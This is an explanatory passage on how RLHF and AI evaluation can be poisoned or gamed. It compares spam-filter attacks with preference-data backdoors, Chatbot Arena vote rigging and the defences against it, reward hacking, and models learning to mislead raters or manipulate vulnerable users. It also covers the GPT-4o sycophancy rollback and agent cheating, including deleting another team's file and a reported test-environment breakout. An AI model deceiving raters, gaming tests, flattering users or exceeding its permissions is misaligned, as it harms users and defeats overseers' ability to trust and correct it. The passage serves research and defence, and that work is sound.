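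A dishonest rater can carry out the RankPoison attack alone. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) describes how the attack reverses selected choices between pairs of answers, so that the reward model learns to favour longer ones. When the attack included a trigger word, the finished model gave unusually long answers to prompts that began with that word and otherwise behaved much as before. This is close to vote gaming, since the rater changes the labels but not the text.

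PoisonBench, a set of standard tests for poisoned preference data, covers attacks that insert a brand or a politician's name into answers, and attacks that make a model less helpful or more toxic when a trigger appears. It reports that even small amounts of poisoned data had an effect, and that models often reacted to variations of the trigger that they had never seen in training. A developer who looked for one exact trigger word could therefore miss other words that also set off the attack.

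The reward model's test scores may not reveal the attack either. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), the poisoned answers mentioned a chosen name in a positive or negative tone. The reward models came to prefer these answers even to the ones people had originally picked, though their training never included that comparison. Their scores on the usual evaluation showed little sign of this preference.

An outsider still has to get poisoned comparisons into a developer's training data. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, October 2026) considers an attacker who offers developers a poisoned dataset that also raises their scores on a well-known test, which gives them a reason to use it.

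In their preference experiment, 10% of the pairs were about AI. In these pairs, the preferred answer criticised AI even though the user hadn't asked for an opinion, while the other answer gave similar information without the criticism. The researchers trained two models with DPO and measured how often each criticised AI in reply to new prompts about it.

| | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
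| Poisoned pairs where the model favours the critical answer, before training | 6.5% | 1.3% |
| The same, after training | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| New prompts answered with criticism, before training | 1% | 1% |
| The same, after training | 30% | 7% |

Both models learned the poisoned preference almost perfectly but seldom acted on it. The DPO formula offers a possible explanation. For each pair, training minimises:

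−ln σ(β × [r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer)])

Only the relative likelihood of the two answers counts. Suppose a model has a 0.001% chance of writing the critical answer and a 1% chance of writing the neutral one. If training changes these to 0.1% and 0.01%, the critical answer becomes ten times as likely as the neutral one, but the model will still write it only about once in a thousand tries.

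Training by imitation was much easier to poison. When Wu and colleagues trained models to copy sample answers, their attacks worked on at least 82% of new prompts that contained the trigger. One attack, which taught models to label any text about AI as negative, worked on nearly 100% of such prompts when 10% of the examples were poisoned. Choosing a label is simpler than writing a critical answer, so the two results aren't directly comparable. The researchers also ran each experiment only once.

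Researchers tried two simple filters on the data for the imitation experiments. One flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability. With its threshold set to flag no more than 5% of clean examples, it caught at most 2.8% of the poisoned ones, because those looked more ordinary than the clean ones. Defences that discard outliers had a similar weakness against spam.

Someone who supplies comparisons has more control than almost any spammer, because they can write both answers and choose the winner. Even so, Wu and colleagues got limited results after poisoning 10% of the pairs, about ten times the share of messages in the SpamBayes dictionary attack. However, a backdoor can stay hidden until someone uses the trigger, whereas a dictionary attack quickly becomes obvious because legitimate mail goes missing.

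### Rigging a chatbot leaderboard

The closest match to vote gaming is on public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the names and turns the votes into scores, using the same formula used to fit a reward model to raters' choices. False votes corrupt the ranking rather than a model, but the ranking can affect which models people use and which companies get funding.

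A spammer can easily recognise their own mail, but someone who wants to promote a model on Arena first has to work out which answers it wrote. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) showed that this is easy in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. They collected models' answers to fixed prompts and trained simple classifiers on the words in them. With well-chosen prompts, the classifiers recognised most of the target models more than 95% of the time.

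They used past votes to simulate an attacker who votes only when the target seems to be present and otherwise skips to the next pair.

| Goal | False votes | Prompts sent |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the fifth-placed model to fourth | 322 | 18,000 |
| Push the leader down to second | 557 | 35,000 |
| Raise the second-placed model to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Raise the fifth-placed model to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |

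The attacker needs few votes but must submit many prompts, because any one model appears in only a small share of pairs. A limit on daily use would therefore make the attack much slower.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to raise a target model's ranking with votes on pairs that don't include it, as well as pairs that do. The scoring formula rates each model by which models it beats, so every score depends on the others. If the target is just behind model B, a vote for model C over B lowers B's score. If the target has often beaten C, the same vote also makes those wins count for more.

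In a simulation with about 1.7 million real votes, an attacker who cast 20,000 false votes across all pairs of models raised a target model by about ten places in the ranking on average. Voting only on pairs that included the target raised it by four. The attacker could still raise the target by at least five places if it never appeared in a pair. These figures assume that the attacker always knows which models wrote the answers. In a more realistic test with 25 models and an imperfect classifier, the average gain was three to five places. In later simulations, *InterPol* (2026), a method for identifying the models, reduced the number of prompts an attacker would need.

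Larger leaderboards are harder to rig. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) studied about 100,000 votes and found that fewer than 2,000 false ones could raise many models by two or three places. The number of false votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the total number of votes. Arena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, so a similar gain there might take around 100,000 false ones. Models on a leaderboard also receive honest votes all the time, which count against the false ones.

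Fleisig and colleagues also found an attack that uses only honest votes, just as a dictionary attack on a spam filter uses only correctly labeled emails. Reka Core was unusually good at Hungarian compared with its rivals. Adding more Hungarian prompts, with votes that people had really cast on such prompts, moved it from 33rd place to 18th. Some models changed rank after only 500 added votes.

Companies that submit models can distort the ranking without voting. In the simulations, adding ten copies of a well-chosen rival moved one model from 19th place to 4th, because the model beat that rival more reliably than its competitors did. Most gains from adding copies were between one and seven places. Combining the copies with selected prompts raised one model by 45 places.

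### Defences on the leaderboards

Min and colleagues tested three defences. The first suspends anyone who keeps making the same choice, such as abstaining. It removed 80% of the gain from an attacker who abstains on pairs that don't include the target, but the attacker can avoid suspension by voting at random on those pairs instead.

The second method compares each user's votes with those of normal users. At first it caught several kinds of attacker. But attackers who used every pair could reduce the detection rate to 20% by casting about a fifth of their votes normally, while losing less than 15% of their gain. Zheleva and colleagues had found a similar problem with spam reporters.

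The third ignores any vote for the weaker model when past votes give the stronger one more than a 70% chance of winning. This reduced the attackers' gain from about ten places to six or seven. It would also discard the votes of the honest users, up to 30% of them, who preferred the weaker model's answer.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight to limit the effect of selected prompts. But an attacker can choose a kind of prompt the operator hasn't thought of. When the researchers divided prompts by features such as creativity or mathematics instead of language, models still gained up to 14 places.

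To counter copied models, they tried giving less weight to wins by low-ranked models. The largest possible gain fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

When Huang and colleagues worked with Arena's developers, the site had bot detection, rate limits and checks for malicious users, and was adding logins and more tests that visitors are human. The researchers concluded that these measures substantially raise the cost of an attack. For ethical reasons, nobody in these studies tried to rig the live ranking, so there is no public measurement of how well the defences work together.

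### Has anyone done this to a real system?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of an outsider deliberately changing a deployed language model through its feedback buttons. The buttons can affect a model's behavior, since honest users' votes have contributed to sycophancy in a deployed chatbot. But the evidence for deliberate attacks on language models comes from experiments, whereas email providers caught spammers casting false votes on a large scale.

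This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Developers rarely disclose which votes they train on, and a false claim about an obscure product could go unnoticed for a long time. Spammers also had an obvious way to make money from false votes, whereas someone who plants insecure code in a chatbot's answers would still have to find a program that uses it and then break in.

The record is slightly less clear for leaderboards. Arena's operators told Huang and colleagues in January 2025 that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. An anonymous internet user has claimed to have voted with a script and won more than $10,000 betting on the result. The operators responded that they had protections against such votes, and the user's claim remains unconfirmed.

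Betting gives people with no connection to an AI company a reason to cast false votes. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* describes a Polymarket market that pays out according to which company's model leads Arena's text ranking at noon Eastern Time on 31 December 2026. Castle sells bot detection, so it has an interest in the problem, but it also reports a case where artificial activity affected a similar bet. In June 2026, a song briefly topped Spotify's US chart, and the betting site Kalshi paid out on that result. Spotify then removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth, too late to change the payout. Nobody has shown that a bettor was behind the artificial streams.

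## What happens when the rated system itself learns to game its raters?

False votes come from people who want a wrong verdict, but training can produce wrong verdicts even when nobody wants them. Suppose every rater is honest, but the reward model has mistakenly learned to score answers too highly when they contain an invented statistic. The policy occasionally writes such an answer by chance. The answer gets a high score, so training makes similar answers more likely, and soon the policy writes them often. This can happen even if the policy has no intention to deceive and nothing inside it marks the statistic as false.

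The training goal described at the start shows how quickly a rare answer can take over. At the best trade-off between a high score and staying near the starting model, each answer's probability is proportional to:

starting probability × exp(r / β)

Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains an invented statistic, and the reward model scores these answers 3 points above all the others.

| Penalty on movement (β) | Answers with an invented statistic |
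|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 29% |
| 0.25 | 99% |

Real training usually stops before reaching this optimum, so the actual shares would differ. The formula gives the same result whether a 3-point lead is deserved or not, so good answers spread in the same way.

The error can also come from the raters. When Christiano and colleagues tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball in 2017, the hand learned to move between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. Gao, Schulman and Hilton mention the case in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) as an example of people choosing what merely looks right. A reward model that predicted the raters' choices more accurately would not have helped, because the choices themselves were mistaken.

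### The spammer and the policy

A spammer looking for words that get email past a filter and an AI model being trained on human ratings both try many variants and keep the ones that work, but they operate under very different conditions.

| | Spammer | Policy in training |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on each attempt | Delivered or blocked | A numerical score |
| Number of attempts | About 3,000 to 69,000 test messages | About 295,000 scored answers in one run |
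| Knowledge of the judge | Guesses from public text and test messages | Only the scores, but every update builds in what scored well |
| Who controls the adversary | The spammer | The developer |

The spammer's numbers come from Lowd and Meek's good-word attacks. The policy's number comes from Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025). In *From Lists to Emojis*, they had a reward model score five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, then trained a policy on the best and worst answers to each prompt. That makes about 295,000 scored attempts, about 96 times as many as the less demanding good-word attack needed and four times as many as the more demanding one.

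A policy also gets more detailed feedback than a spammer does. Its scores immediately show which of two bad answers is less bad, while a spammer can't tell which of two blocked messages came closer to getting through.

The policy's advantage is smaller than the raw counts suggest. The spammer used every test message to find one list of words, whereas the policy had only five tries at each question. A rating error is therefore easy for the policy to find mainly if it affects many questions, as a general preference for long answers does. The policy can also raise its score by writing better answers, while a spammer cannot turn an unwanted advertisement into wanted mail.

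### Rising predictions and falling quality

Economists call the underlying problem Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues worked out how this happens as a policy moves away from its starting point.

Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They had it pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs and used these choices to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy to score highly on the smaller models.

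They tried reinforcement learning and also a simpler method called best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true score followed these curves:

Best-of-n: true score = d × (a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: true score = d × (a − b × log d)

Here a describes how much the policy gains at first, and b describes how fast the reward model's errors reduce that gain. Under best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b, while the predicted score keeps rising. The researchers chose this formula from results with n up to 1,000, and it still fitted well when they tested it with n up to 60,000.

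When a policy is trained to maximise a reward model's score, the quality of its answers can fall, not just stop improving. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn to always score longer answers higher. This works for ordinary answers, but the policy will eventually write answers longer than any in the comparisons, and at those lengths the extra text makes them worse.

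Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline. At any given distance from the starting model, the true score was about the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty only had the effect of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warned that this finding might depend on their settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far a given number of comparisons lets a developer go. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to:

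√min(K, log M)

K is the KL divergence the developer allows, and M is the number of comparisons. Raising K above about log M gains nothing and risks overoptimisation. More ratings help only slowly, because going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable improvement by about 41%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge, this formula fitted better than the alternatives tested.

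No people rated answers in either study, so the curves leave out human rating errors like the one with the robot hand. Gao and colleagues also noted that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and that their formulas might fail for policies that can.

### Bold text and gibberish

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues tested which features reward models overrate by making pairs of answers that differed only in formatting, with 200 pairs for each type of formatting. An unbiased judge would choose each version half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text in 89.5% of pairs and the version with a list in about 76%. One widely used open reward model chose bold text in 95.5% of pairs.

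People may also prefer lists, though less strongly. In about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, 38.8% of the winning answers contained a list, compared with 31.7% of the losing ones. The winning and losing answers also differed in content, so the lists may not be why they won.

A small amount of biased data is enough to teach a reward model to prefer bold text. The researchers added pairs in which the bold version always won to a set of 71,600 comparisons. About 500 such pairs, 0.7% of the data, raised the reward model's preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%. Policies trained against the biased reward models then used more bold text and lists. Formatting is much easier to change than the quality of an answer, so training can exploit it sooner.

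Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found a stranger error in the top-ranked model on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. They had a language model write answers, replaced each word fragment with a different one according to a fixed scheme, and sent the resulting nonsense to the reward model. They trained the language model using only the reward model's scores.

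| Text | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 |
| Random fragments | −3.4 |
| Gibberish, first replacement scheme | 33.6 |
| Gibberish, second replacement scheme | 43.8 |

Under the first scheme, 97.6% of the gibberish responses outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt, and under the second all 800 did. By the usual formula for rater preferences, a 16-point lead means about one rater in ten million would prefer GPT-5's answer.

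Ordinary training would be unlikely to produce such output. The researchers deliberately pushed the search out of natural language and switched off the KL penalty, and any developer who glanced at the output would see that something was wrong. But their result shows that a good score on a standard test is weak evidence that a reward model will stay accurate against a policy that searches for its errors.

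### Human raters after RLHF

Errors are more dangerous when people can't see them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch.

The study used two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, a model wrote a solution to a hard problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and they could run the program and write their own tests. Raters earned more money for correct judgments.

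The researchers trained one reading model against a reward model built from human judgments of similar arguments, and another against a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded solutions that passed the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program. They then compared ratings on 250 questions per task before and after RLHF.

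| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, the raters did worse than chance. The raters were still working at least as hard, using the full three minutes for reading and spending slightly longer on programs after RLHF than before.

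After training, the reading-comprehension model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so the students had to rely on tests. Its wrong programs could pass every test a student wrote, even though those tests were never used in training.

Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll later examined the code behind this study. Their critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports that the training program cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained. The reward models never saw the stories. A policy trained this way can't improve by being right, only by becoming more persuasive.

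The critics repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly improved but didn't fall. They did not repeat the part with human raters or rerun the other two cases. About a third of the problems in the programming task were also truncated, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect there.

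The original researchers defended the setup as realistic in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that many companies cut long texts to save computing power and that real raters often lack time to check a long source. But their paper had not mentioned the missing stories and had presented the training as standard.

The critique undermines the reading results as evidence about ordinary RLHF. The results still suggest, more narrowly, that when a policy can't find the right answer and the judge can't check it, training rewards whatever sounds right. That situation is rare for simple questions, but it is the focus of scalable oversight research.

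### Manipulating only the users who fall for it

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Carroll, who co-led the study, advised the critique of Wen and colleagues.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with ordinary safety training, using the KTO method described earlier. Another language model played the users and voted. The researchers set up four kinds of conversation:

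- In therapy-style chats, users wanted approval for harmful behaviour such as drug use.
- In booking chats, the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see the error.
- In advice chats, users were unsure whether to try something harmful.
- In political chats, users revealed their opinions in their questions.

When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use, told users that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of harmful choices and agreed with extreme political views.

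Real users would often object to some of this, so the researchers made a more realistic version of the therapy setting. Only 2% of users in it would reward harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give these users harmful encouragement and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

A policy that tells the two groups apart gets the highest score, because encouraging nobody would lose the approval of the 2% and encouraging everyone would lose the approval of the other 98%. The forged PayPal message that fooled SpamOrHam voters was written for strangers, but a chatbot can adapt its answer to what a user has just revealed.

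The result resembles the backdoors that dishonest raters can plant, except that nobody planted this one and its trigger is a type of person. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity did not detect it at all, and the model scored the same after training with users of whom 2% were vulnerable as it had before. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking chats the model stopped lying and instead tried to talk users out of their trips.

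Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way than users, who often reveal a lot about themselves in the conversation they are about to rate. A policy usually has no information about which paid rater will judge its answer, so training rewards only tricks that work on raters in general.

The study used only simulated users, because training a chatbot to manipulate real ones would be unethical. It shows what the training method does if some users vote this way, but not how many real users would, or whether a model could recognise them from less obvious clues.

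### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, a milder version of this problem appeared in ChatGPT, which had millions of users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

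The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also suspected that the votes had amplified the problem, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. This account doesn't show that the votes alone would have caused the sycophancy.

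OpenAI tested the update before release. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to the testers' impressions and released the update.

The trial with users was a poor check on this fault. It relied partly on thumbs-up votes, the same kind of signal that OpenAI had added to training, so an answer that got undeserved approval in training would probably get it again in the trial.

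By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT‑4o, which took about 24 hours. In its statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Nobody attacked ChatGPT here, and the votes were presumably honest. They accurately recorded what users liked at that moment. Honest reports of unwanted newsletters can similarly mislead a spam filter, but then other subscribers only miss a newsletter, whereas ChatGPT's flattery reached people who had asked it for advice about their lives.

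### How often current models cheat

Most current systems also train on tasks with automatic checks. Many work as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools and have more ways to cheat than chatbots do.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, one agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using.

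| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceX) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The wide range suggests that cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains its models, and that developers can greatly reduce it. But the range doesn't show which part of the training matters, and human ratings may have little to do with the cheating.

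In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the rates at which older models tried to cheat in cybersecurity tests without being prompted to. All five models did so, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*. For instance, they searched the internet for solutions or attacked systems outside the task. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the model that checked the records may have missed some cases. The two sets of rates aren't comparable because the tasks and the definitions of cheating differ.

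AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had cheated. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that they acknowledged it less than half the time. AISI cautioned that a model can cheat without anything like a human intention to deceive.

### Is training an opponent?

A sceptic can argue that this looks less threatening than spam because developers control the system that games its raters, while mail providers had no control over spammers. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days. A developer can also read a policy's answers, fix the reward model and retrain the policy. Fluri, Chandna and Carroll found that a policy with enough information became more accurate instead of more misleading. The low cheating rates of some current models also suggest that corrections work.

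Training also does not plan ahead as a spammer can, for example by building up trust for weeks and then abusing it. It only strengthens behaviour that the policy has already tried and that scored well, so it has no direct way to find a plan that succeeds only after the developer has stopped checking.

These arguments are strong as long as the developer can see the fault. The standard tests Williams and colleagues used did not detect it, and OpenAI's trial users liked the flattery. Wen and colleagues point out that developers who check a few answers by hand are human raters too, and can be misled in the same way.

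The lack of foresight may also be temporary. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained language models to write programs and scored the programs with incomplete tests that had three deliberate loopholes. In their main experiment, the pass rate on these tests rose to 86%. On the full tests, which were not used in training, it peaked at 49% and then fell to 12%.

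One of the model's tricks was to return an object that counts as equal to anything, so that every comparison with the right answer succeeds. Early in training, the model's written reasoning described this as a valid solution. Later, the model wrote that the trick didn't solve the problem but would pass the tests. Before cheating became common, the researchers could already measure the model's growing ability to predict what the tests would accept, and this ability forecast how much it would cheat later.

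Retraining did not remove the model's ability to cheat. When the researchers closed some of the loopholes, the model used the others. When they rewarded it for passing the full tests, it mostly stopped cheating, but it quickly started again once the flawed tests came back. The experiment used a program as the judge and made cheating unusually easy, so it is weak evidence of how fast the same thing would happen with human raters. But it does suggest that a policy can stop cheating without losing what it learned.

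Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, has taken a more pessimistic view than the sceptics. Wen and colleagues cite his 2019 essay *What failure looks like* for the concern that RLHF, which is meant to keep AI under control, might instead make people falsely believe they are in control.

The experiments and the cheating rates show that models can learn to game their grading, but not that people will lose control of AI as a result. That outcome depends partly on whether cheating spreads from the task where a model learned it to more serious misconduct elsewhere, and some evidence suggests that it can. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) cites an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. It also describes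 an incident in July, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

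## Which anti-spam defences carry over to the oversight of AI?

Most of the defences that worked against spam have some counterpart in AI training, and researchers have tested several of them. But each defence relied on conditions that email provided, such as millions of users who reported spam without pay. The table compares those conditions with what an AI developer has.

| Defence | What it relied on in email | What an AI developer has |
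|---|---|---|
| Frequent retraining | Free and prompt reports from users | New ratings, which cost money and take time |
| Training on attacks | Samples of disguised spam | Attacks the developer can generate itself |
| Rejecting harmful examples | Trusted mail to test the filter on | Comparisons on which people often disagree |
| Choosing and weighing raters | Users who mostly recognise spam | Raters who may all miss the same error |
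| Evidence beyond the text | Server addresses, signatures and links | Tests, activity logs and the model's internal activity |
| Raising the adversary's costs | Spammers with bills to pay | A policy that pays for nothing |

### Refreshing the reward model

Lowd and Meek restored their filters by retraining them on disguised spam. A developer can do much the same by having people rate the policy's latest answers and retraining the reward model on those ratings. If the policy has started to invent statistics and the raters notice, the new reward model should learn to score such answers lower.

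These labels are harder to get than spam reports. Someone already reading a message can report it with one click, but a developer usually has to pay for ratings, and difficult answers take time to judge. Meanwhile, the policy can produce hundreds of thousands of scored answers.

A pessimist can argue that the policy will always find the errors first. A spammer has to decide to attack, but training pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including its errors. A more capable reward model might not be safe either. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. Their program won 97% of its games against KataGo, although training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. A Go program is built to withstand opponents, so a reward model may be even easier to exploit.

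The reply is that a reward model only has to be roughly right about the answers the policy gives now, until the next ratings arrive. It doesn't have to withstand every possible answer. Each new set of ratings makes a little more training safe, and at the end the developer keeps the policy and can discard the reward model. On this view, a reward model that is easy to exploit isn't dangerous in itself, but it is expensive because it needs fresh ratings more often.

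Much of this disagreement is about how much training the policy needs between rounds of ratings. If RLHF mainly brings out abilities the model already has, a little training may be enough. Teaching a model to do something better than any person can would probably take much more, and new ratings might not be collected fast enough.

The two sides also disagree about whether ratings given after a model has learned a bad habit remove the habit or teach the model to hide it. The programming experiment with three deliberate loopholes gives some support to the pessimist, who expects hiding, because the model mostly stopped cheating under better tests but started again when the flawed ones came back.

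Mail providers could not undo what spammers had learned, but an AI developer can return to a copy of the policy from before the fault appeared and train it with the corrected reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested repeated retraining with a simulated judge. Overoptimisation became less severe in later rounds, but each round also brought a smaller improvement. Restarting every round from the original model was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that started from a later version often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

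That is good evidence for both refreshing the reward model and restarting the policy. But the simulated judge was right by definition. Human raters may approve an answer because it fools them, in which case collecting new ratings will repeat the mistake.

### Training on attacks the developer writes

Mail providers mostly had to wait for spammers to invent a disguise, but an AI developer can train its own attacker and fix the faults the attacker finds before any policy exploits them.

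Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to write answers that one reward model likes and another dislikes. The attacker tries to maximise:

R₁(answer) − λ × R₂(answer)

R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, and R₂ is the score from the second one. The formula applies only if R₁ is above the average for ordinary answers to the same prompt. If the two scores are far apart, at least one reward model must be wrong. The researchers set λ to between 8 and 12, which favours answers the second model scores very low. These answers are more likely to really be bad.

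Researchers attacked three leading reward models and asked four people to judge 50 pairs of answers for each method. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the attacker's answer higher and the people preferred the other one. This happened in 100% of pairs for a reward model with 27 billion parameters, 83% for one with 70 billion and 79% for one with 340 billion. Replacing words with synonyms, as Karlberger and colleagues had done to spam, succeeded at most 20% of the time.

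The three reward models had surprisingly crude faults. One gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another accepted gibberish in the middle of a long answer, and the third favoured answers without punctuation.

To fix such faults, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 new comparisons to the training data of a smaller reward model. Each comparison paired an ordinary answer with one of the attacker's and labelled the ordinary one as better, so nobody had to rate anything. After two rounds, the attack stopped working. Policies trained against the repaired reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as before.

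The second result is more convincing, because ordinary policy training tests the reward model differently from the attack it had learned to resist. But the repair mostly delayed the decline, and in the simulated setting the best policy was only slightly better than before. The repaired reward model scored 84.0 on a standard test, up from 83.3, so a developer relying on that test would hardly have noticed the improvement.

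The method misses errors that its two reward models share, because the attacker looks for answers on which they disagree. If both learned from raters who like flattery, for example, both will overrate flattering answers. The method also tripled the computing time, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. The developer pays for both the attack and the defence, whereas spammers pay for their own test messages.

### An auditor inside the reward model

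*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tries to cover that blind spot by training two networks against each other. The Hacker writes answers and is rewarded more when they score highly and the Auditor doesn't detect the hacking. The Auditor uses the reward model's internal activity just before scoring to estimate the probability, A, that the answer deserves its score.

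Once the Auditor is good enough, the researchers stop training it and use it in ordinary RLHF, where it changes each answer's score from r to:

r × A^γ

The number γ sets how much an answer's score falls when the Auditor gives it a lower probability of being genuine. With γ = 2, an answer given a 90% probability keeps 81% of its score, and one given 20% keeps 4%.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Sycophancy here is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. The last column gives the share of programs that cheat the tests, for example by containing the expected outputs.

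| Training | Sycophancy | Length of summaries, in tokens | Programs that cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% |
| Method of Bukharin and colleagues | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained once on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

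The Auditor removed nearly all the extra sycophancy and barely reduced helpfulness, which was 78.6 compared with 79.2 under ordinary RLHF. The method in the fifth row is the most similar to retraining a spam filter once on disguised mail. It helped, but the policy still learned to exploit the repaired reward model.

An Auditor can help because a single score discards information. Among high-scoring answers, the reward model's scores averaged .91 for genuine answers and .89 for exploitative ones, so they barely distinguished the two. The Auditor's scores averaged .89 for the genuine answers and .21 for the exploitative ones.

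However, an Auditor needs training on roughly the right kind of cheating. When Beigi and colleagues trained one on sycophancy or on length, it ranked a genuine program above a cheating one only 55–58% of the time, little better than guessing. An Auditor trained on programs did so 84% of the time. Exploits carry over to other tasks more easily than the ability to detect them does. A Hacker trained only on programs raised sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, although it got no reward for flattery.

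The Auditor also needed reliable examples of good answers, so the researchers took answers that people had preferred and checked them against results known to be correct. Such checks are possible for programs and factual questions, but not for the tasks where raters most need help. The researchers acknowledge that faults in the preference data itself may require other methods.

### Rejecting harmful comparisons

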